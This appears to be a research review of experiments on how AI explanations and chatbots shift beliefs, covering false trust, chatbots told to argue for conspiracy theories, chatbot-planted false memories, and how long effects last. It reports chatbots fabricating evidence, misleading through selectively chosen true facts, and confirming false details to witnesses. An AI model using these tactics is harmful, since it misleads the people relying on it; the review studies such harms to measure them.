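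People's ratings of their own understanding differed little between the two tasks. Readers of written explanations rated their understanding at 4.40 out of 5 on the law school questions. A separate group working on visual puzzles rated theirs at 4.10, although they corrected only 16% of the AI's wrong answers.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations on people who would struggle to check the answer themselves. High-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly solved eight problems from India's engineering entrance exam. The AI had solved four of them. Participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer, and the other four also saw, respectively, the model's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, a one-sided explanation defending the answer, and arguments for and against it.

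| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

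One-sided explanations produced the most over-reliance, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept. But they produced less of what Palod and colleagues call "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, than no explanation did. The explanations led people to accept a few more wrong answers, but they raised acceptance of right answers by more, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of everything accepted.

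By the paper's own definition, false trust was highest with no explanation, yet the paper states that reasoning traces and explanations significantly increased it. The groups were too small to settle most comparisons. For example, the 95% confidence interval for false trust runs from 38% to 57% with no explanation and from 36% to 53% with a one-sided explanation. The evidence for showing both sides is stronger. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with arguments for and against, and people who saw both sides judged the AI's answers more accurately than people who saw no explanation.

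Ratings of helpfulness would have favoured the wrong design, because people most often rated the one-sided explanations helpful. Similarly, when people found the raw reasoning helpful, they judged 56% of the AI's answers correctly and accepted 87%. When they didn't find it helpful, they judged 67% correctly and accepted 36%.

### What a point on the scale means

One objection to all these ratings is that a point on a scale has no fixed meaning, since one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. Random assignment helps by spreading people with different rating habits across the groups, and comparing people with their own earlier ratings helps further, but neither makes the steps on the scale equal. A move from 50% to 60% raises the odds that a claim is true from 1:1 to 1.5:1, while a move from 89% to 99% raises them from about 8:1 to 99:1. Both are belief shifts of 10 points, but the second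 would require evidence about eight times as strong.

It is better to ask people for probabilities, as Wu and colleagues did for factual claims, because researchers can then check calibration. The five-point confidence scale in the puzzle experiment doesn't allow this. Researchers can tell that confidence rose when accuracy did not, but they can't tell whether a confidence of 3.81 is too high for people who are right 48.8% of the time.

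### Telling researchers what they want to hear

Participants may also guess the purpose of an experiment and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The risk seems high when researchers ask participants what they believe, show them an AI's answer and then immediately ask again.

The direct evidence on whether participants go along with a hypothesis they know about is fairly reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2019) told some survey participants what the researchers expected to find. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports that the test included more than 12,000 people and that this information did not alter the treatment effects. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites the same result, along with a comparison by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) in which designs that question the same people repeatedly gave similar results to designs that compare separate groups. In *Just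 the Facts*, on conspiracy beliefs, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found that an AI's arguments still changed minds when participants knew beforehand that it would try to persuade them.

Researchers can also check self-reports against records. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment in which 73% of respondents correctly named political attitudes as one of the study's topics. Official turnout records showed that 28% of participants had falsely claimed to have voted. If a wish to look good had produced the attitude changes, those who misreported voting should have shown larger changes, but the effects were nearly identical among people who had reported their voting accurately.

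Demand effects are still possible in experiments with AI answers, because participants who believe their task is to work with an AI fact-checker may see following it as part of the job. But a wish to please does not easily explain the pattern that Wu and colleagues found. Eager participants would have had little reason to move less for emphatic answers than for neutral ones, or to move against the AI in almost a fifth of trials. Participants also earned a bonus for accuracy on the factual claims, which gave them a reason to report what they really believed.

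### When a shift is harmful

The most serious objection is that a shift towards a claim is harmful only if the claim is false. The AI that Wu and colleagues tested was always right on factual claims, so the average shift of 15.4 points was an improvement, and the harmful shifts were those away from the AI's position. Participants took the correct side on 80.0% of these claims, up from 63.3%.

The remedy is to score beliefs against the truth. For a single claim, this means replacing the AI's position in the formula for belief shift with the true answer:

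shift towards the truth = t × (belief after − belief before)

Here t is +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. This measure equals the ordinary belief shift when the AI is right and has the opposite sign when the AI is wrong. The Brier score also accounts for where people started. If a reader moves from 20% to 45% on a false claim, their score worsens from 0.04 to 0.20. If the claim is true, the same movement improves the score from 0.64 to 0.30. For ratings that aren't probabilities, the gap between true and false items serves a similar purpose, as in the headline experiment.

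Neutral wording was the most persuasive in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, but the AI was never wrong. Scoring against the truth therefore can't show whether neutral wording would also be the most damaging when the AI is wrong. Readers might spot a false answer more easily, or they might be persuaded by it just as much.

Scores on a handful of claims can also reward overconfidence. Someone who jumps to 99% on weak evidence gets an excellent Brier score if the claim happens to be true. Their overconfidence shows up in the score only over many claims, some of them false.

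Opinions often have no correct answer to score against. Participants moved an average of 10.9 points towards the AI on opinion statements, which is a reasonable measure of influence. Whether that influence was harmful depends on things slider ratings don't measure, such as whether the AI left out the best arguments on the other side.

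## Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories: belief, correction and sharing

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood by comparing AI that corrected people with AI that misled them, in a sample of 3,996 US adults. Correcting people had no advantage over misleading them in the average effect on belief, but it had a clear advantage in the effect on what they were willing to post online.

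Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, explained why they half believed it, and rated its truth from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 went on to talk with a chatbot, which the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Most participants sent it four or five messages. Participants rated the theory again straight after the conversation.

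The chatbot differed between the four studies. Study 1 (1,092 people) used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without safeguards, and Study 2 (814 people) used the standard version. Study 3 (818 people) used the standard version with an added instruction to argue truthfully. Study 4 (1,272 people) used four newer models from different companies. In every study except Study 3, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, whichever side it argued for.

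Belief in a conspiracy theory is only a proxy for false belief. The theories participants chose included the claim that the moon landings were a hoax, which is false, and the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is unsettled. Believing an unsettled theory more strongly doesn't necessarily move someone away from the truth.

### Average belief and large changes of mind

In Study 1, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, and this measure showed no truth advantage (the extra persuasive power an argument has when its conclusion is true). In Study 2, the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points, so its safeguards made no detectable difference.

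Belief fell by 40 points or more for 16% of people whose chatbot argued against their theory, but rose by that much for only 7% of those whose chatbot argued for it. Rises of 10 or 20 points were more common than falls of the same size. Costello and colleagues suggest that the misleading chatbot convinced many people that their theory might have some merit, while the honest one led a smaller number to abandon theirs.

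If people act on a theory only after a large change of mind, the average again obscures the changes that matter. The misleading chatbot produced fewer than half as many large changes as the honest one, but it did produce some. One participant's belief in the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99. The participant told the chatbot that people needed to stand up to those in power and demand an end to the spraying.

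The slider may account for part of the difference, as the rating scale may have in the headline experiment. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but rise by only 35, so large falls would be more common if more people started in the upper half of the range.

### The effect of recruiting undecided people

Costello and colleagues recruited undecided people so that they could randomly assign similar participants to both groups, because firm believers and firm sceptics differ in too many other ways. But truth may matter least for undecided people.

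Jones and colleagues had chatbots argue for right or wrong answers to questions about science, logic and probability, and estimated the truth advantage at different levels of confidence.

| Confidence in first answer | Persuaded when the chatbot was right | Persuaded when the chatbot was wrong | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Confidence made people much harder to talk out of right answers but only slightly harder to talk out of wrong ones. The advantage of right answers also depended on discussion. When the chatbot stated an answer without arguing for it, people followed wrong answers about as often as right ones.

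If conspiracy theories work the same way, people who firmly and correctly reject a theory would be harder for a chatbot to persuade than the participants in these studies were. This would protect fewer people than their confidence suggests, because in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### No group without a conversation

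None of the four studies had a control group that skipped the persuasive conversation. In Study 1, the two chatbots moved belief about 26 points apart, and random assignment makes that figure fairly reliable. But attributing a rise of 13.6 points to one chatbot and a fall of 12.1 to the other assumes that belief would otherwise have stayed the same. Participants had just written down their reasons for half believing the theory, and that alone might have changed their belief a little.

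| Change that would have happened anyway | Effect of arguing for the theory | Effect of arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Up 3 points | +10.6 | −15.1 |
| Down 3 points | +16.6 | −9.1 |

Each point of drift changes the difference between the two effects by two points. An upward drift of three points would turn "no truth advantage" into an advantage of 4.5 points, and a downward drift of three points would make the false side look much more persuasive. It is therefore much safer to conclude that a chatbot can raise belief in conspiracy theories than that it raises belief exactly as well as it lowers it.

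*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports an experiment in which two AI models arguing for wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 and 17.5 percentage points compared with a control group.

### Trust in AI

Participants also rated on a seven-point scale how much they generally trusted AI such as ChatGPT. In Study 1, trust rose by about half a point after the chatbot argued for the theory and by a little over a third of a point after it argued against the theory. Participants also rated the misleading chatbot as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger and more informative. Study 2 had the same pattern. One likely reason is that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the misleading chatbot agreed with them while the honest one challenged their judgment.

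Users would therefore have rated the misleading chatbot more highly, much as they did one-sided explanations. It is less clear whether the extra trust is itself a harm. Across the four studies, people who trusted AI more at the outset changed their beliefs more in whichever direction the chatbot argued, although frequent AI users were harder to persuade. The link with trust suggests that added trust could make the next false answer more persuasive. But people who trust AI differ from people who don't in other ways, so it doesn't show that raising someone's trust makes them easier to mislead.

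The trust result is also less consistent than the belief result. When Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four studies in which the chatbot followed its instructions, the pattern reversed, and people rated the chatbot that argued against the theory slightly higher. Trust was slightly higher too. In their discussion, they still write that trust rose more after misleading conversations, which matches Studies 1 and 2 but not the pooled figures. Participants also gave these ratings before they learned that the chatbot had misled them, so the extra trust may not have lasted once they knew.

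### An immediate correction

Everyone who had heard a chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims one by one. It had been given the transcript of the first conversation and the first chatbot's instructions. In Studies 1 and 2, belief after the correction was a few points lower than before the first conversation.

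After the correction, people believed their theory less than they had at the start. But they still believed it more than people who had heard only the case against their theory, who finished about 12 points below their starting point. If one chatbot misleads someone and another promptly corrects them, they may end up better informed than before, but worse informed than if the first chatbot had been honest.

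The correction was also tested under very favourable conditions. It came within minutes, addressed the exact claims the person had just read, and was written by a model that had information about how the first one was meant to mislead. People misled outside an experiment usually have none of these advantages. Participants had also just confirmed that they had probably seen false claims, so they could easily guess which way the researchers expected their ratings to move.

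In Study 4, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed down. They didn't simply turn against whatever the first chatbot had told them, which gives some reassurance that the correction did more than prompt the expected answer. Nobody measured whether the corrected beliefs rose again over the following weeks.

### Telling the chatbot to be truthful

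In Study 3, the researchers told the chatbot to always use accurate and truthful arguments and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion. To measure accuracy, they used one language model to split each conversation into separate factual claims and another, with web access, to score each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). Claims that scored below 40 counted as false.

The share of false claims among those supporting the theories fell from 22.8% in Study 2 to 5.9% in Study 3, and the average rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.55. The instruction did not make the chatbot less persuasive when it argued against a theory, so it created a truth advantage that the standard model lacked.

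Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the chatbot didn't follow its instructions. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for the theory, it didn't really try, and often ended up arguing against the theory while presenting accurate information. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, belief rose by about 7.6 points, which was 64% of the rise in Study 2.

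These figures suggest that more accurate but weaker arguments cut the rise from 11.9 points to roughly 7.6, and that the conversations in which the chatbot didn't try cut it by roughly another three. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the chatbot's failure to follow its instructions, but on this calculation weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of it. A model that follows instructions more reliably might therefore lose the rest of the safeguard's benefit.

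The comparison is also between two separate studies. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the truthful or the unrestricted version, and the participants in Study 3 were about 11 years younger on average. The two samples were probably similarly easy for a chatbot to persuade, though, since arguments against the theories worked equally well in both.

### Why checking each claim misses the problem

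Most of the claims the chatbot made in support of the theories were accurate, even when it was free to invent evidence. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3, close to the average for all conversations in each study.

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to give a misleading impression. It differs from lying, which requires a false statement, and from lying by omission, which is passively failing to mention something relevant.

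A chatbot could argue that the moon landings were a hoax by pointing out, accurately, that NASA seems to have erased its original Apollo 11 data tapes, that the flag moves in the footage, and that the US government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union. It could leave out that copies of the broadcast survive, that the flag moved because astronauts were handling it, and that laboratories in many countries have studied the moon rocks. A fact-checker who checked each statement separately would find no errors, because the falsehood is in the conclusion the reader draws.

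A chatbot that states only true facts, and so has an average accuracy score of 100, can still mislead people by leaving other facts out. Suppose someone considers a theory as likely to be true as false, and ten independent facts bear on it. Three of the facts each double the odds that the theory is true, and the other seven each halve them. Someone who learns all ten should end up with odds of 1 to 16, or a probability of about 6%. Someone who learns only the three favourable facts, and treats them as a fair sample, ends up with odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%.

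A reader who knew that the chatbot was choosing facts to suit one side could discount them, because an advocate can find a few suggestive facts about almost anything. But participants in these studies rated their beliefs before learning that the chatbot had misled them.

Checking for missing facts would catch some of this, but not all. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 versions of language models six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against. The models summarised the facts once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as a university that wanted more students to enrol. The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. It mainly affected the order and wording, so that favourable facts tended to come earlier and costs sounded smaller ("just $8,900"). A checker would find every fact present and correct, and could see the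 slant only by comparing the two summaries. Giannouris and colleagues did not test how much such a slant changes what readers believe.

People also find misleading statements hard to identify. Two of the researchers in the study by Jones and colleagues sorted conversations by the methods of persuasion used in them, and they agreed least about which ones contained true but misleading statements. Their agreement on that category was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with a typical 0.62 for the other categories. Persuaders who were free to lie relied on misleading statements alone in only 1.4% of conversations. A rule against false claims may therefore replace some lies with true but misleading statements that are harder to detect.

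A study of Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines suggests that counting only the posts fact-checkers flag as false can miss much of the harm. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, flagged posts lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per user, compared with 2.28 points for vaccine-sceptical posts that had not been flagged. One unflagged story was about a healthy young person who died after a vaccination, which is rare. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains that the unflagged posts were less persuasive per view, but far more people saw them. An experiment that measured only the effect of seeing a post would have ranked the flagged posts as more harmful.

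### Four newer models, and what people would post

Study 4 added a measure of what people might pass on to others. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. Five language models scored each post's stance, from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it). The main measure combined the two ratings:

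(stance − 50) × likelihood of sharing / 100

A post with a stance of 80 scores 18 if its author is 60% likely to share it, while a post with a stance of 95 scores only 4.5 if its author is 10% likely to share it. Costello and colleagues also report a simpler measure, the percentage of people who wrote a post in favour of the theory and rated their likelihood of sharing it above 50. The last column of the table shows this percentage, and the whole table covers only people whose chatbot was instructed to argue for the theory.

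| Model | Followed the instruction | Supporting claims that were false | Change in belief (points) | Change in people willing to post in favour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused in 15.6%, although it had the same instructions as the others. People were less convinced of the theory after talking to it. The truth advantage is large, but readers contributed little to it because GPT-5.2 seldom gave them a misleading argument to resist. To a lesser extent, the chatbots in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also abandoned their assigned position more often when it was false (8% of conversations) than when it was true (one of 1,467).

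The other three models show again why a count of false claims is a poor guide to harm. The share of Claude's claims that were false was about half that of Grok's or Gemini's, but Claude raised belief by at least as much. Its larger effect than Gemini's is probably not due to chance, though its larger effect than Grok's could be.

When Claude, Grok and Gemini argued against the theories, they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points, which is similar to the rises in the table. Arguing for and arguing against a theory differed much more in their effects on posting. Across all four models, hearing the case against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in favour of it by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share willing to post against it by 22.2, whereas none of the increases in the last column of the table is statistically significant.

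Costello and colleagues calculate that arguing against the theories changed posting about three times as much as arguing for them in conversations where the model followed its instructions, and 28 times as much across all conversations. The second ratio is so much larger because the full sample includes GPT-5.2's refusals and reversals, which brought the average effect of arguing for a theory, the ratio's denominator, close to zero. The smaller ratio is the better guide to how people respond to misleading arguments, but the full sample is more useful for judging what happens when someone asks these particular models to mislead people.

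The difference probably arises because people are more careful in public than in private, since posting something false can damage their reputation. It remained among people whose own belief had not moved towards the chatbot's position, which fits this explanation. But because there was no control group, the results can't rule out that writing a second post about a conspiracy theory makes people more cautious even without a chatbot. That would exaggerate the effect of arguing against the theory and hide part of the effect of arguing for it. General caution can't fully explain the results, though, because people also became much more willing to post against the theories.

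Measures of posting mostly capture harm to other people. Someone who comes to believe that a vaccine is part of a plot may refuse it without ever posting about it, and only the belief measure would detect the change. The results of Study 4 are fairly encouraging about the spread of conspiracy theories, but not about the effect on the people who talked to the chatbots.

The posts were also imaginary, because the researchers did not want to cause people to publish conspiracy theories. *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys* (Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) found that stated willingness to share correlates with actual sharing on Twitter. But that study covered existing news articles, and people's answers may be a weaker guide to whether they would share posts they had written themselves, a few minutes after a chatbot changed their minds.

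## Misleading questions in a witness interview: how long effects last

In the conspiracy experiments, people rated their beliefs within minutes of the conversation, so the results don't show how long the changes lasted. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested people immediately and again a week later. The study is early, and its chatbot ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. But its results illustrate how the same data can support two descriptions of an effect, "unchanged" and "reduced by a third".

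Two hundred people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery in a shop, then played Pac-Man for a couple of minutes. The researchers randomly split them into four groups of 50. The control group had no interview. The form group answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. The scripted group got the same questions from a chatbot that moved on after each answer, and the generative group got them from a chatbot that also commented on the answers.

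One misleading question was about a security camera near where the robbers left their car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. The generative chatbot confirmed false details like this when people accepted them, often elaborating, and cast doubt on people's answers when they didn't. When one participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing it.

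After another short game, all 200 participants answered 25 questions about the video on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five questions were about false details, and an answer above 4 to any of these counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the participants answered the same questions again. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the averages.

| Group | False memories out of five, same day | After a week | Gap to control, same day | After a week | Persistence |
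|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 1.02 | – | – | – |
| Form | 1.08 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 81% |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 | 1.28 | 0.82 | 64% |

The best-known figure from the study is 36.4%, which is the average number of false memories per person, 1.82, divided by the five questions. It is a share of responses, as the abstract states, although other parts of the paper call it a share of users. The average doesn't show how many people the chatbot misled. It would be 1.82 if 91 people in every hundred accepted two false details each, or if about 36 accepted all five. The chatbot also didn't cause all of these errors, since the control group had false memories on 10.8% of the same questions.

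### "Unchanged" and "reduced by a third"

Chan and colleagues report that the number of false memories among participants who used the generative chatbot stayed constant over the week. That group's average barely changed, but the control group's nearly doubled. The gap between the two groups therefore fell from 1.28 to 0.82, or 64% of its original size.

Both descriptions are correct. If a witness wrongly identifies someone by a tattoo, that person has reason to care about the total number of false details, wherever they came from. A police force deciding whether to use the chatbot needs to know the gap, because witnesses would have made some of those mistakes anyway.

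The two descriptions also rank the interviews differently. False memories rose significantly in the control and form groups but not in the chatbot groups, so Chan and colleagues suggest that chatbots may create more stable false memories. However, the form's effect lasted best when measured against the control group. The generative chatbot's lead over the form fell from 0.74 to 0.38 after a week and was no longer statistically significant.

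These ratios are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the generative and control groups runs from about 0.9 to 1.7 on the first day and from 0.4 to 1.3 a week later. If each person's scores at the two times correlate at about 0.5, the interval for how much the gap shrank runs from roughly zero to 0.9. So the effect may have shrunk by much more than a third, or hardly at all.

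Even a larger study can leave a lot of uncertainty about how long an effect lasts. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people for two weeks after an AI conversation meant to make them more open to being wrong. It reports a persistence of 1.02, which suggests no fading, but the confidence interval for the change is consistent with anything from about half the original effect to one and a half times that effect.

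### Why the control group got worse

The control group heard no misleading questions from an interviewer, but the memory test itself mentioned the false details. People had to say whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car, or a robber with a tattoo. A week later, some may have remembered the tattoo without remembering that it came from a question.

Forgetting could also explain the rise. As their memory of the video faded, people may have answered based on what seemed likely, and robbers often arrive by car. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found that people relied more on false claims after a week, even in groups that had never received those claims, and offers a similar explanation.

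How much of the chatbot's effect lasted depends on which explanation is right. If ordinary forgetting caused the rise, 1.02 is the right comparison, because a real witness's memory would have got worse too. If the test caused it, the control group had also been exposed to misleading suggestions, and the 64% probably understates how much of the effect remained.

One way to separate these explanations is to test different details each time. Shah and Knott (2023), in *The detrimental effects of delay on the endorsement of misleading details*, did this in an experiment without AI. Forty-six people looked at pictures of an assault, a cemetery and a restaurant, then answered questions that slipped in false details. For large invented objects, such as a pigeon on a hedge, people who had read the false detail accepted it 53% of the time on the first day, compared with 13% for details they hadn't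 been misled about. A week later, the figures were 33% and 28%. Nobody had been tested on these objects before, so the rise from 13% to 28% supports the forgetting explanation, although each figure comes from only 22 or 24 people.

After a week, smaller false details, such as the colour of someone's top, had lost nearly all their effect for the cemetery and the restaurant, but their effect did not shrink detectably for the assault. Chan and colleagues may still have found an effect partly because their video showed a robbery, which is closer in emotional content to an assault than to a restaurant meal.

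Repeated testing may also have sustained the chatbot group's false memories. People misled by the chatbot made as many errors after a week as they had at first, whereas those misled in Shah and Knott's study made fewer. Someone who has already told researchers that they saw a tattoo may give the same answer again.

Measuring a memory can also improve it. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) had a chatbot ask witnesses straightforward questions ten minutes after an event. In a full interview a week later, these witnesses recalled an average of 57 correct details, compared with 38 for people who had given no early account. Both groups made about the same number of errors. The harm in the robbery experiment therefore came from the misleading questions and comments, not from the use of a chatbot. *The effect of testing can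 increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* reports that an extra memory test can make people more or less open to false details, depending on the delay.

Researchers can avoid most of this by using new items in each session, as *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) did when it tracked unaided accuracy over four weeks. New items can't show whether a particular false memory survives, so the best alternative in that case is to test some people only on the first day and others only at the end.

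### Confidence after a week

Chan and colleagues also scored confidence in false memories from 0 to 3. In the generative group, it averaged 1.02 on the first day and 1.12 after a week, compared with 0.48 and 0.68 in the control group. The gap shrank from about 0.55 to 0.44, so 80% of it remained.

After a week, the generative group was significantly more confident in its false memories than the scripted group, even though the two groups no longer differed detectably in how many they had. Someone who only counted false memories could have concluded that the chatbot's comments made no lasting difference. Confidence in true memories did not differ between the groups at either time.

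However, the confidence score depends partly on the number of false memories. A false memory required a rating of at least 5, which gives a confidence of at least 1, so an average of 0.48 must include zeros, presumably from people who had no false memories. The difference in confidence may therefore partly reflect the difference in the number of false memories.

### Later experiments on false memories

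Some of the same researchers tested a subtler approach in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025). They gave 180 people a news article and then an AI-written summary, a conversation about the article with a chatbot, or neither. Some of the summaries and chatbots were honest, and others mixed false details with true ones.

In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), people who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories. The misleading summary produced only slightly more false memories than the honest conditions, and that difference could have been chance. Unlike the chatbot in the robbery study, the misleading chatbot also left people less confident in what they correctly remembered. If confidence had been the only measure, the chatbot's users might have seemed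 suitably cautious.

This result, from a newer model (GPT-4o) and different material, supports the finding that a conversation can plant false details. It doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested memory only on the same day. Another experiment, described by the MIT Media Lab, used pictures instead of conversation. AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images roughly doubled false recollections.

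Older research without AI suggests that some planted memories last far longer than a week. *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory* describes a study in which Zhu and colleagues gave people false descriptions of events they had seen in pictures, then retested them about a year and a half later. Some still remembered the false version.

### Persuasion after months

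The longest follow-up of AI conversations is about political persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders argue for positions on UK policy, while a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated their views again.

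The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers had asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave them another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

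This AI was arguing for a policy rather than planting false facts. Some of its claims were inaccurate, but the researchers measured agreement with the policy, which has no correct answer, rather than memory of an event. People can also return to an old political opinion, while a witness can't rewatch the video. The results therefore don't show that false memories would fade to a seventh.

Two studies of AI persuasion had shorter follow-ups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and the effect on their views fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 over three weeks.

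| Study | What changed | Delay | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | False memories | 1 week | 64% |
| Velez and colleagues | Views of social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political attitudes | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political attitudes | 5 to 10 months | about 15% |

The rows don't form a single curve, because their topics, models and participants all differ. Still, the last two rows suggest that fading slows down. If 40% of an effect remained after one month and it kept shrinking at that rate, only about 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. A short follow-up is therefore a poor basis for predicting the results of a long one.

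As with the witnesses, how long the effect seems to last depends on the comparison group. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) compared an AI conversation with a textbook passage for correcting false beliefs about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. The AI's advantage over the textbook was still there after ten days but had gone by two months. At that point, both groups still believed the myths less than a control group that had received no correction.

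A later measurement also helps address the worry that participants tell researchers what they want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such behavior is hard to reconcile with an effect still present months later.

### Who comes back

People who return for a follow-up may differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot misleads 100 people, raising belief in a false claim by 30 points in half of them and by 10 points in the rest, for an average of 20. A month later, the effect on each person is the same, but only 20 of the more strongly affected people return, along with 40 of the others. The average effect among those who return is 16.7 points, so only 83% of the original effect appears to have lasted.

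Calculating both averages from only the people who returned would fix this example, and Hackenburg and colleagues did this for their figures of 12.9 and 1.9. It wouldn't help if the people who returned were also slower to forget. Only six of the 200 people in the robbery study were missing, so dropout can't have affected its results much.

Another remedy for dropout is to give more weight to returning participants who resemble those who didn't return. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, had an AI argue against conspiracy theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. About a month later, people who had talked to it scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories, which was just statistically significant. After reweighting, the difference was 2.3 points and no longer significant.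 Although 872 of 1,042 people returned, the effect was so small that even this modest dropout changed the conclusion.

### What happens in between

People also hear new information between the two measurements, most clearly when researchers correct them. *Debriefing works* reports that false memories of invented news stories fell from 12% to 7.25% after researchers told participants that the stories were fake. That fall may combine the effect of the correction with natural forgetting, so it doesn't measure forgetting alone. The immediate correction in the conspiracy experiments causes the same problem.

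Control groups may hear the false claim elsewhere, which can make the effect seem to fade even when none of the misled people have recovered. Suppose belief is 60 among people a chatbot misled and 40 in the control group. The claim then spreads on social media, and belief in the control group rises to 52 while the misled group stays at 60. The difference between the groups has fallen from 20 to 8, so measured persistence is 40%.

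Repeated exposure does not necessarily sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave people a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single, openly persuasive conversation.

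Timing partly explains the tenfold difference, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the quiet arguments had up to eight weeks to wear off. There was also little repetition to test. The persuasive chatbot never mentioned the policy to forty per cent of the people assigned to it, and it mentioned the policy in an average of only two or three conversations per person.

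### When a short-lived effect does full harm

How long an effect lasts matters less than whether it is still present when someone acts. Suppose one false answer raises belief by 30 points for three days and another raises it by 5 points for a year. The first answer has six times the effect on someone who makes a single decision on the second day. But for someone who makes the same decision every day, such as whether to take a blood pressure pill, the second answer does about 20 times as much harm over the year (5 × 365 against 30 × 3), assuming harm is proportional to the increase in belief.

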